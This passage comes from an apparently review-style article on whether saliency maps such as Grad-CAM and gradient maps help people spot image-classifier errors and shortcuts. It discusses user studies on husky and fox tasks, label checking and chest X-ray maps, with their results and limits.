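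They proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats it almost word for word, still as a hypothesis. A direct test would be to add marks of several sizes to the same photographs, train a classifier on each version, and give people coarse or fine maps of each. If the hypothesis is right, Grad-CAM should outperform the fine maps for the largest marks and lose that advantage as the marks shrink. For now, the experiment gives good evidence that a coarse map beats a plain gradient map for a large background cue, but only weak evidence that the order reverses for small cues.

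### Why did no map help with the foxes?

The fox task is the closest of the three to everyday error diagnosis, because nobody had built a shortcut into the classifier and half of the pictures were its real mistakes. People without maps predicted the classifier's output 60 per cent of the time, when always naming the right species would have scored 50 per cent. None of the six methods improved on the score without maps, and the Grad-CAM group scored lowest, at 54 per cent. An overall test found no significant differences among the eight groups, so the slightly higher scores of the fine maps are no reason to prefer them.

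Colin and colleagues looked for an explanation in three properties of the maps. The first was faithfulness, which they measured as 1 minus the deletion score. The fox maps were no less faithful than the others, so low faithfulness does not explain why they did not help. In the two tasks where maps did help, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Insertion scores and a third measure, μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better.

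Colin and colleagues worry that research which pursues faithfulness may be making maps less useful. That conclusion goes further than the data, which cover only six methods per task. Deletion scores also partly reflect how a network reacts to unnatural edges, so their weak relationship with usefulness may come from measuring faithfulness poorly. A map that points to the wrong cue can't teach a person the right rule, except by luck. But the results do show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that people will learn anything from a map.

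The second property was complexity, measured by JPEG file size. In the husky task, simpler maps were more useful, and Grad-CAM's were the simplest. In the leaf task, the relationship was inconclusive. Grad-CAM's maps also suit large cues, so the husky result cannot establish whether they were more useful because of that or because they were simpler. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity does not explain why they failed.

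The third property was how alike the marked parts of the two classes looked. Colin and colleagues cut out the patches each method ranked highest and compared them between classes using LPIPS, a measure that compares a neural network's responses to two images and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. They subtracted the LPIPS score from 1, so a higher value means the patches look more alike. The values were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes.

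In the husky task, this measure ranks the six methods in the same order as their Utility. Grad-CAM had the least similar patches and the highest Utility, while the two methods with the lowest Utility had the most similar patches. Patches of snow and grass look different, so a person can guess the rule from them. A less accurate map might mark fur in both classes, which would make its patches more alike. In this task, the measure may therefore partly show whether a method found the background.

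Colin and colleagues suggest that maps stop being useful once similarity passes a certain level, but integrated gradients was an exception in their leaf results. Its similarity was 0.411, slightly higher than any method had on foxes, and it still gave a significant benefit. Gradient times input had the highest similarity on leaves, 0.44, and the lowest Utility, but similarity and Utility had no clear relationship among the other five methods.

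The interpretation behind the measure, that maps show where to look but not what matters there, is more convincing than the threshold. A finer map of the foxes' ears, for example, could narrow down the location but would not show which property of the ears matters. Colin and colleagues conclude that people may need another kind of information alongside the map.

The fox result has another possible explanation. A biased husky classifier makes many mistakes for one reason, which a person can learn from a few examples. An ordinary network may confuse foxes for many reasons, such as the light in one photograph and the angle of the head in another. Fifteen training images might then be too few for participants to learn a general rule, even if every map were correct and easy to read. The experiment cannot separate this problem from the limits of saliency maps, because participants predicted outputs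 for new images and did not have to explain any single error.

### A graph of several regions

Shitole and colleagues tried to provide some of the missing information by showing how regions work together. Their structured attention graph starts with up to three minimal sufficient explanations, chosen to share as few patches as possible. Below each one, the graph shows what is left after removing a single patch and how confident the classifier is when given only that remainder. Each further level removes another patch, and a branch ends once confidence falls below 40 per cent.

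In one of their examples, a VGG network labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence on the shore looks like the side of a cart, and its reflection is below it. With only the fence and the reflection visible, the network's confidence in "shopping cart" was above 83 per cent. It fell to 52 per cent with the fence alone, and the reflection was not enough by itself. A saliency map could mark both places, but it would not show how much the reflection adds to the network's confidence.

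Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, divided into three groups. One group saw the graphs, one saw Grad-CAM maps, and one saw maps from I-GOS, the finer of the two map methods. Each student answered questions about ten ImageNet photographs. For each question, they saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the copy they thought the classifier would be more likely to give its original label. They answered once without an explanation and again with one.

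Participants answered an average of 8.6 out of 10 questions correctly with the graphs, 5.4 with I-GOS and 5.3 with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give 5. If each group had 20 people, the averages for the two maps have a standard error of about a quarter of a question, so neither is clearly better than guessing. The graphs' advantage over both maps is far too large to be due to chance.

The two kinds of map therefore did equally badly, but the questions were about whole patches from a 7 by 7 grid, so the finer map's extra detail could hardly help. The questions also depended on combinations of patches, which a single map does not describe. This may be why Grad-CAM was so much less helpful here than in the husky task, where one rule about the background applied to every picture.

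The questions suited the graph much better. The graph lists the classifier's confidence for many sets of patches, and the students had to compare its confidence for two more sets. They could click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. The two copies in a question did not appear in the graph, so the students had to reason from similar cases, but the explanation was very close to the test. Colin and colleagues hid their maps during testing, while Shitole and colleagues left the graph on the screen. Their result shows that people can use information about combinations of patches when they have it in front of them, but not that they could find a shortcut or explain a mistake, since none of the questions asked for either.

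Shitole and colleagues recruited another 40 students to find out which parts of the design mattered. One group saw the graph but could not click to highlight parts of it. The other could click, but saw only the sufficient regions at the top, without the smaller sets below them. Both groups did significantly worse than the group with the full version. The graph without highlighting still gave significantly better results than Grad-CAM or I-GOS. Showing several explanations side by side was therefore less useful than showing what happens when patches are removed.

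The students also rated how sure they were of each answer. With a single map, they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, but with the graph they were less confident when they were wrong. This could matter in diagnosis because a person who misreads a map and feels certain has no reason to check further.

Students took longer to answer with the graph than with a map, and longer still when they could not use the highlighting. *How explainable AI affects human performance* describes a trade-off in which single maps lead to faster but less accurate answers. The graphs also take longer to compute. On one graphics processor, an explanation took an average of 3.7 seconds with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, while the graph took 20 seconds with the narrowest search and 38 with the widest. That is acceptable for studying one puzzling error but would be slow for looking through thousands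 of images.

### Recognising the object and rating the map

Two user studies from 2026 also favour particular kinds of map, but their tasks are further from diagnosis. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP, their shape-based method, with Grad-CAM and two methods that score regions, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP. They gave 43 people 20 ImageNet photographs each. For each photograph, participants saw one heatmap and a masked copy that showed only the area the map ranked highest, then chose the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". Every method revealed the same amount of a given image, so none could do better simply by showing more.

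Participants named the object correctly 91.7 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7 with MorphoSHAP, 85.6 with ShapBPT and 81.6 with PartitionSHAP. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP significantly improves people's ability to identify the class, but Grad-CAM scored higher, and the significant result came from an overall test, which shows only that some of the methods differ. They also say that MorphoSHAP was the least demanding because it had the shortest median decision time, 6.8 seconds, but their test found no significant difference in time. Small differences deserve some caution because the paper reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 photographs each would give only 860.

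Prabhakaran and colleagues call this task forward simulation, a term that usually means predicting a model's output, but their participants had to name the object in the photograph. The two tasks have the same answer when the classifier is right for a sensible reason, but they can conflict when it is wrong. If a classifier labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow, a correct map would reveal mostly snow, and the participant would probably fail to name the dog. A map that wrongly marked the dog's face would lead to a correct answer. Maps that show a recognisable object therefore score well, and a map can score badly because it reveals the kind of fault that someone debugging the classifier needs to find.

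After each answer, participants saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two they found clearest and most accurate as explanations. MorphoSHAP received 60.1 per cent of the choices, ShapBPT 24.6 and Grad-CAM 15.2. Grad-CAM was well behind here, although it had come first when people had to recognise the object. Participants were not told what the classifier relied on, so they could judge the maps' clarity but not their accuracy. The study also included no map of single pixels, so it cannot show whether people do better with coarse or fine maps in general.

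Bhusal and colleagues studied only fine maps. They showed gradient maps from three networks to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. The images were small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and everyday objects from CIFAR-10. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

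| Network's training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

All three sets of maps had a resolution of one pixel, so the ratings measure how much people dislike speckle, not how they feel about fine resolution. Even the best maps scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. Smoothing clearly affected which map people found easiest to understand, but raised trust by only 0.06 points.

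The students' comments suggest that they judged the maps by how well the marked pixels fit the object. They complained that maps from the ordinary network marked irrelevant pixels, and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object better. But they did not know which pixels the networks had used, so an untidy map they disliked could have been the correct one. No one had to decide whether a classification was right.

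Fine maps with less speckle may still help people find a cue. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, participants who had studied SmoothGrad maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who had studied plain gradient maps of the same network. In the leaf task, both groups were right about 85 per cent of the time, so removing speckle may help mainly when the cue is large.

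## Do the maps show that a single prediction is wrong?

In the fox task, no map helped people learn which animals the classifier would confuse. Checking a new prediction is easier in one respect, because the viewer can see the output and only has to judge whether it is correct. But a map can help with this only if maps of wrong predictions look different from maps of right ones, and if the viewer can recognise the difference without knowing the true label.

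### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen and colleagues gave people this task, using a ResNet-34 classifier. Each of their 320 lay participants judged 30 labels, with the same kind of help for all 30. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them.

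All five groups saw the label and its confidence. Four of them also saw either a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, the classifier-independent map of the most prominent object, or the three training images of the predicted class whose features in the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to the photograph's. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the label was right.

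| Help in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neither saliency method had a clear benefit on ImageNet, because with about 30 people in each group, two averages would typically differ by about 2 percentage points by chance. People shown the nearest training images made significantly better judgements than those shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. On dog breeds, people shown extremal perturbation maps or nearest images did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, better than any group did on dog breeds.

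The heatmaps look more useful in the weighted estimate for ordinary ImageNet photographs, which excludes the adversarial images. A rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 would be right 80.8 per cent of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 per cent of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. However, people beat the rule by 6 to 8 points whether they saw the prominent-object map or a map from either of the two saliency methods, so at least part of the improvement seems unrelated to what the classifier used.

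People can judge a classifier's labels more accurately on ordinary photographs without catching more of its errors. Suppose a classifier is right 73 per cent of the time, and a person accepts 90 per cent of its right labels and rejects 60 per cent of its wrong ones. The person is then right 82 per cent of the time. If a map makes them more trusting, so that they accept 96 per cent of the right labels but reject only 50 per cent of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 84 per cent even though they miss more errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, except for the group with the prominent-object map, which tended to reject more.

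An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows why a heatmap may not reveal an error. A classifier labelled a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, "lorikeet". The Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird, as it probably would have if the label had been right. The nearest training images showed the blue and orange pattern of real lorikeets, which the bird in the photograph lacked. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often mark only the main object, whether or not the label is correct. A viewer who does not know what a lorikeet looks like needs that information to spot the error, and a map of the bee-eater does not provide it.

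Similar examples can also mislead people. On adversarial dog images, both the heatmaps and the nearest images tended to make people agree with wrong labels, and showing only the classifier's confidence worked best. The heatmaps often covered a broad part of the dog's body instead of a feature that could identify the breed. The nearest images often showed a breed so similar to the true one that lay participants could not tell them apart.

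For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, localisation scores correlated weakly with people's accuracy, at 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. For extremal perturbation, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, all the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The study had localisation scores only for photographs with correct labels, so it cannot show whether a well-placed map helps people reject a wrong label.

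The 11 experts in the study were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the six who used nearest training images. No experts worked without an explanation, so it is unclear whether Grad-CAM raised or lowered their accuracy. With so few people, the difference between the groups may depend on who was in each one.

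### How pilot studies excluded the finest maps

Nguyen and colleagues planned to test gradient maps, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for pixels. They dropped all three after a pilot study because the maps seemed too noisy to be useful. Extremal perturbation, which they kept, combined masks covering 2.5 to 20 per cent of the image and smoothed them heavily. The main experiment therefore compared two localised methods, so it cannot show whether a fine map would have revealed more errors.

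Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) made a similar choice before their user study in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. They considered gradient maps, integrated gradients, LIME and RISE, but kept only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because these gave the simplest maps, with little noise and few separate regions. This is sensible if the aim is to find a method people can use, but it means the evidence about fine maps comes mainly from the cleanest ones. Researchers judged the others by their appearance before measuring whether they helped.

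*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) covers nine methods, most of which score single pixels. In one experiment, people saw a photograph of an animal and four maps, one for each of the classifier's four most likely classes, and had to pick the map for the true class. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Method | Correct map chosen |
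|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 35.8% |
| Gradient map | 31.7% |
| FullGrad | 23.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 22.2% |

Contrastive excitation backprop is the contrastive version of Zhang and colleagues' method. FullGrad adds information from the network's intermediate layers to a gradient map. The results matter for diagnosis because someone who doubts the label "wolf" could compare its map with the map for "husky". With integrated gradients, people could not tell which map belonged to the true class. They did better with Grad-CAM but still chose the wrong map more than half the time.

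Samuel and colleagues also showed people misclassified photographs with a map for the true class and one for the predicted class. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the maps justified the mistake. The average ratings ranged only from 3.11 for integrated gradients to 3.38 for GradientSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and the standard deviation for each method was more than 1. Grad-CAM's coarse maps scored 3.22 and the fine gradient maps 3.26, so neither kind stood out. FullGrad had the second-highest rating, 3.36, although people had been unable to pick out its map for the true class. Participants already knew that each label was wrong, so a high rating does not mean that the maps would have helped them notice the error.

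### Predicting when a classifier will fail

A person may also use maps of earlier predictions to learn when a classifier is likely to fail. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a VGG16 network that could recognise 20 kinds of object would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs.

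For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three and wrongly reported one in the other three. Half of the participants saw saliency maps of these examples, but nobody saw a map of the new photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network. They tended to mark the contours of objects, which most people in the pilot studies preferred to LIME's superpixels.

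People who saw maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not, a difference that was just statistically significant. But the network was wrong on 8 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always expected a mistake would have scored 57 per cent. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of the correct detections, 46.9 per cent of the false alarms and 36.7 per cent of the misses, while guessing would have given 50 per cent for each. They expected the network to be right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right only 42.9 per cent, and this optimism led them to overlook errors.

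The maps may still have helped with errors more than these figures suggest. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give slightly higher accuracies, 49.2 per cent for false alarms and 43.8 per cent for misses. They do not explain the difference, but the higher figures may cover only the people who saw maps. If so, the other results imply that maps raised accuracy from about 30 to 44 per cent on misses and from about 45 to 49 per cent on false alarms, while accuracy on correct detections stayed at about 79 or 80 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement would then have been on errors, although people would still have mispredicted more than half of them. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individual types of outcome. They did not fully balance the order of the photographs, and they included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

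Missed detections are especially hard to understand from a map. If a network fails to detect a horse, it has probably found little evidence for one, so the map has little to highlight. A person may notice that the horse's legs are hidden or the picture is dark, but a map of the evidence for "horse" marks neither.

Maps also changed what people paid attention to. When asked which features the network used, people without maps named specific features of the animal or its equipment, such as ears, legs or a saddle, in 54.6 per cent of their answers. With maps, the share rose to 83.9 per cent, and people mentioned the background and colour less often. This focus on specific features is useful if the network relies on the legs, but it could distract someone from an error caused by the lighting.

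In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested a later stage of diagnosis, when the person already knows that the classifier is wrong. They showed 150 online workers misclassified images with the correct labels and asked which wrong label the classifier had given. Saliency maps lowered the workers' average accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. People with maps saw Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation and SmoothGrad together, so we can't tell from this result whether coarse or fine maps caused the drop.

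The harm depended on the cause of the error. *How explainable AI affects human performance* found that maps lowered people's accuracy when the confused classes looked alike or when the classifier had relied on the background. They made no difference when the dataset's label was wrong, when the classifier had named another object in the picture or when it had used only part of the right object. The harm with background errors is surprising, because a map over the background should reveal the cause. One possible reason is that a person who sees that the classifier relied on snow, for example, still has to guess whether it answered "wolf", "ski" or "snowplough".

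### Maps designed to reveal the answer

The maps in these experiments might have failed because they were inaccurate. To test how much a better map could help, Im and colleagues made artificial "oracle" maps whose patterns indicated the correct answer. The oracle highlighted most test images with the same answer in the same way. All the participants had experience with machine learning.

In one task, participants chose which of two classifiers was more likely to be right about a given image. Both were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one was trained on a faulty dataset that labelled cars, vans and trucks as positive. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's output. All participants first studied 32 examples. Some saw maps only with these examples, and others also saw maps during the test.

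| Map | When people saw it | Choosing the right classifier | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle | Examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

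After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the six conditions with maps differed significantly from the condition without maps in either task. However, the groups were small, and each average was uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. In the task of choosing a classifier, accuracy was 7.8 points higher when people saw the oracle throughout, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 21. The study therefore gives no clear evidence of a benefit, but it cannot rule out a large one.

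With SmoothGrad, people who saw maps only with the examples chose the right classifier 80.0 per cent of the time, while those who also saw them during the test did so 48.9 per cent of the time. This gap is much larger than expected by chance, although it stands out partly because it is the largest in the table. Participants' descriptions suggest an explanation. Across all the methods, people who had maps only with the examples often compared a new image with similar ones they had seen, while people who had maps throughout mostly tried to interpret each map by itself. A fine-grained map may therefore help someone learn how a classifier behaves but still mislead them about a particular image.

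The maps also seem to have distracted people from simple patterns. In the blurring task, if a classifier had found no bus or train in an image, blurring the image did not make it find one. Of the people without maps, 83.3 per cent described this pattern, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 33.3 per cent of those with the oracle. In the other task, the oracle helped people describe how the classifiers differed. Of those who saw it, 41.7 per cent mentioned that one classifier falsely reported cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7 per cent of those without maps. However, the people who saw the oracle still did not make significantly better choices about individual images.

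### Does it matter whether the map lies on the chest?

If people fail to spot errors, the problem may be the maps or how people read them. Chapagai and colleagues tested the maps without human readers, using a computer to check where each map's weight fell. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from new NIH patients, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi (counted as one site). Each model made 303,768 decisions on 25,554 X-rays, covering 12 possible findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the site and the model.

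The check rests on the idea that evidence for a chest disease should lie in the chest. An algorithm outlined the thoracic region $R$, which contains the lungs and heart, in each X-ray $\Omega$. The anatomical enrichment of a map $L$ is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}.$$

Enrichment is the share of the map's positive weight that lies in the thoracic region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the weight, the enrichment is 1.5. A map with its weight spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1.

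For comparison, Chapagai and colleagues used the decision margin, which measures how far the classifier's probability $p$ is from the threshold $t$ for reporting a finding:

$$m=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

They used the area under the curve to measure how well each score separated right from wrong positive findings. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen right finding scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM maps.

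| Site | Margin, convolutional network | Enrichment, convolutional network | Enrichment, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.522 |

At the NIH, the enrichment of the convolutional network's maps was slightly worse than guessing at identifying errors. The margin identified errors only modestly well, but it did better than enrichment at every site. In Hanoi, where enrichment was informative for this network, keeping the half of the findings with the largest margins would lower the share of false ones from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would lower it only to 50.3 per cent.

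The convolutional network's maps usually had their weight on the chest whether the finding was right or wrong, with a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67. Fewer than 3 per cent had an enrichment below 1. A false finding still comes from something that looks like evidence, which in a chest X-ray is usually in the chest. The averaging identity for class activation maps means that only the location of the weight could have added information to the score, and location was a poor guide to correctness.

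A weak signal can still be useful in combination with a stronger one. Chapagai and colleagues therefore fitted a formula that estimates the probability that a decision is right:

$$s=\sigma\big(\gamma_0+\gamma_1\hat m+\gamma_2\hat g+\gamma_3\hat E\big).$$

Here $\hat m$ is the standardised size of the margin, $\hat g$ is the disagreement between the model's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image, and $\hat E$ is the enrichment. $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. They fitted the formula on half of the NIH test patients. On the other half and at the other hospitals, they compared it with a version that omits enrichment. For positive findings, adding enrichment changed the area under the curve by between −0.023 and +0.005. The limit of 0.011 on any gain comes from the confidence intervals.

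The loss of 0.023 in Hanoi occurred because a pattern in the NIH data did not hold there. Among NIH findings with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the formula gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, findings with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right, so the formula adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction. Refitting it with Hanoi labels corrected the sign of the weight but did not produce a clear improvement.

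Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart are concentrated on the chest and those for fluid around the lungs are more spread out. If the classifier is usually right about hearts and often wrong about fluid, concentrated maps will seem to indicate correct findings, even if enrichment can't identify which heart findings are wrong. If the classifier is better at fluid than at hearts at another hospital, the pattern will reverse. When Chapagai and colleagues tested each finding separately, enrichment was better than guessing in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site for the convolutional network, and in none of 23 for the transformer.

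The maps contained some information about missed findings. For the convolutional network, the maps were more concentrated when it had missed a disease than when it had correctly reported none. The network had often found evidence of the missed disease, but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already captures most of this information. Refitting the formula with labels from each hospital gave gains of 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons outside the NIH, so the map may help a little with missed findings if a hospital has its own labelled cases.

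Finer maps gave similar results. Chapagai and colleagues also measured the enrichment of LIME and SHAP maps on up to 500 X-rays per site. For the convolutional network, the area under the curve was 0.496 with LIME and 0.454 with SHAP at the NIH, and 0.600 and 0.556 in Hanoi. For the transformer, it was between 0.470 and 0.544 with both methods at every site.

This is not a fair test of fine detail, however, because enrichment only measures whether the weight is in the chest. Suppose a classifier reports a collapsed lung because it detects the drain that doctors insert to treat one. A fine map might trace the drain, and a radiologist could then see that the classifier was relying on the treatment, but enrichment would still be high because the drain is inside the chest. The study gives strong evidence against using concentration in the chest as an automatic warning, but it did not test whether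 radiologists could find errors by looking at the maps, or whether another summary would work better.

Another problem with the NIH results is that software extracted the labels from radiology reports. Some findings counted as wrong may therefore be right, which would make any error detector look worse. The Stanford and Hanoi labels came from several radiologists and are more reliable, but enrichment still did not improve the detection of wrong positive findings on these two datasets.

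### The tasks that benefited from maps

*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55 per cent found a benefit in at least one condition, 70 per cent found no effect in at least one, and 30 per cent found a cost. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a single study can have different results in different conditions.

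Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias in the classifier. They also helped people learn how a classifier distinguished similar classes, or learn to make such distinctions themselves. They did not help people understand why a classifier confused similar classes, and the review found no convincing evidence that they help people classify images. In five studies, people had to predict whether a system's answer was right, which is close to checking a single prediction. Maps helped in two studies, did not help in two, and helped in the fifth only when the answer was wrong.

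The effect also depended on the task. Maps usually helped people more with wrong predictions when they were trying to understand the classifier, but helped only with right predictions when they were trying to interpret the image. In one medical study, maps improved doctors' diagnoses when a disease was present, but led them to see disease in healthy patients. A doctor using a classifier in practice is mainly trying to interpret the image, so the results for that task are more relevant to everyday checking.

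The review concludes that the choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference overall. Results varied between methods in 53 per cent of the studies, but 79 per cent compared several methods, so many had a chance to find a difference. The largest differences arose when people had to recognise an object from only the parts a map selected, a task in which the map determines what they can see. Grad-CAM appeared in 57 per cent of the studies and integrated gradients in only 15 per cent, so there is much less evidence about fine maps than about coarse ones.

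One study in the review, by Famiglini and colleagues, directly compared broad and detailed maps for radiologists diagnosing bone fractures. The radiologists were more accurate with the detailed maps, but only if they were more experienced. A fracture can be a thin line, and an experienced reader is more likely to know whether the marked line is a break or a normal feature of the bone. For less experienced radiologists, the map's colours mattered more than its level of detail.

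## Which maps reveal that a model has learned a misleading cue?

The user studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance* suggest that maps help people most consistently when the task is to find a bias in the classifier. Researchers compare kinds of map on this task by planting a cue in the training data, such as a marker or background tied to a class, so that they know what a faithful map should highlight. They can't check maps this way on ordinary errors, such as the misclassified foxes in Colin and colleagues' study, because nobody knows what the classifier relied on.

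A good test also includes a classifier that never saw the cue in training. If the cue is a white square in the corner and a method highlights it for this classifier too, the method is probably responding to the contrast in the image, and its maps cannot distinguish a faulty model from a sound one.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested maps on four kinds of fault: a classifier that relies on the background, wrong labels in the training data, a network that has lost some of its trained weights, and inputs unlike anything in the training data. They compared 15 methods, not including Grad-CAM. Thirteen score single pixels, while LIME and KernelSHAP score segments of the image.

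In the background test, every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown these backgrounds without animals, the trained network chose the matching animal 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. Each saliency map was then compared with two versions of a correct map. The even version gives the whole background the same weight and the animal none. The weighted version varies the background's weight according to a saliency map of the same background without an animal.

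The comparison used the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small windows $a$ and $b$ at the same place in two maps, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The score for a whole map is the average over all windows. Identical maps score 1, and maps of random noise scored about 0.000003 in this test.

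| Method | Similarity to the even version | Similarity to the weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a background cue. Neither pixels nor segments score consistently higher, since LIME is slightly below the gradient map in one column and slightly above it in the other. VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad are harder to judge. Both involve squares, so a pixel with a tenth of the largest gradient gets only about a hundredth of the largest score. The resulting maps are probably very sparse, which would explain why they look nothing like an evenly marked background. But two nearly black maps have a high SSIM wherever both are black,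 because the constants then dominate the formula. VarGrad's 0.98 may therefore reflect how much of its map is dark more than how well it marks the background.

The other faults were harder to see in the maps. To test whether the maps reveal wrong labels, the researchers flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images, then compared the map of a mislabelled image with the map of the same image from a network that had learned the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so they looked much the same. A dog labelled "bird" is still the main object in the picture, and a map of where the network finds its evidence does not show whether the label was right.

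Networks trained to classify digits, birds and dogs, or ImageNet photographs were tested on unfamiliar inputs, in this case pictures of clothing. Their gradient maps looked moderately similar to those from a network trained on clothing, with an SSIM of 0.57 to 0.70, but the pixel rankings were unrelated. A viewer could recognise a shirt in either map and miss the difference. The methods that alter the gradient calculation failed on networks that had lost the weights of their upper layers, as they had in the earlier randomisation checks.

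### Did testers use the maps?

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80 per cent reported experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time with the model's labels and one kind of map, always fine-grained, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale.

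The testers firmly rejected a model with random weights in its last layer, a model trained on random labels, and a normal model that had to label breeds it had never seen. They mostly cited the labels as their reason and rarely the maps. This is sensible, because someone who sees a pug labelled "beagle" can tell from the label alone that something is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that testers might rely less on labels in a field they know nothing about.

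In the background shortcut case, the model had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and blue sky for the Chihuahua. The testers saw dogs on these same backgrounds, so most of the model's labels would have been right, and the maps were the main evidence of a fault. The table gives the average ratings.

| Map | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
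|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

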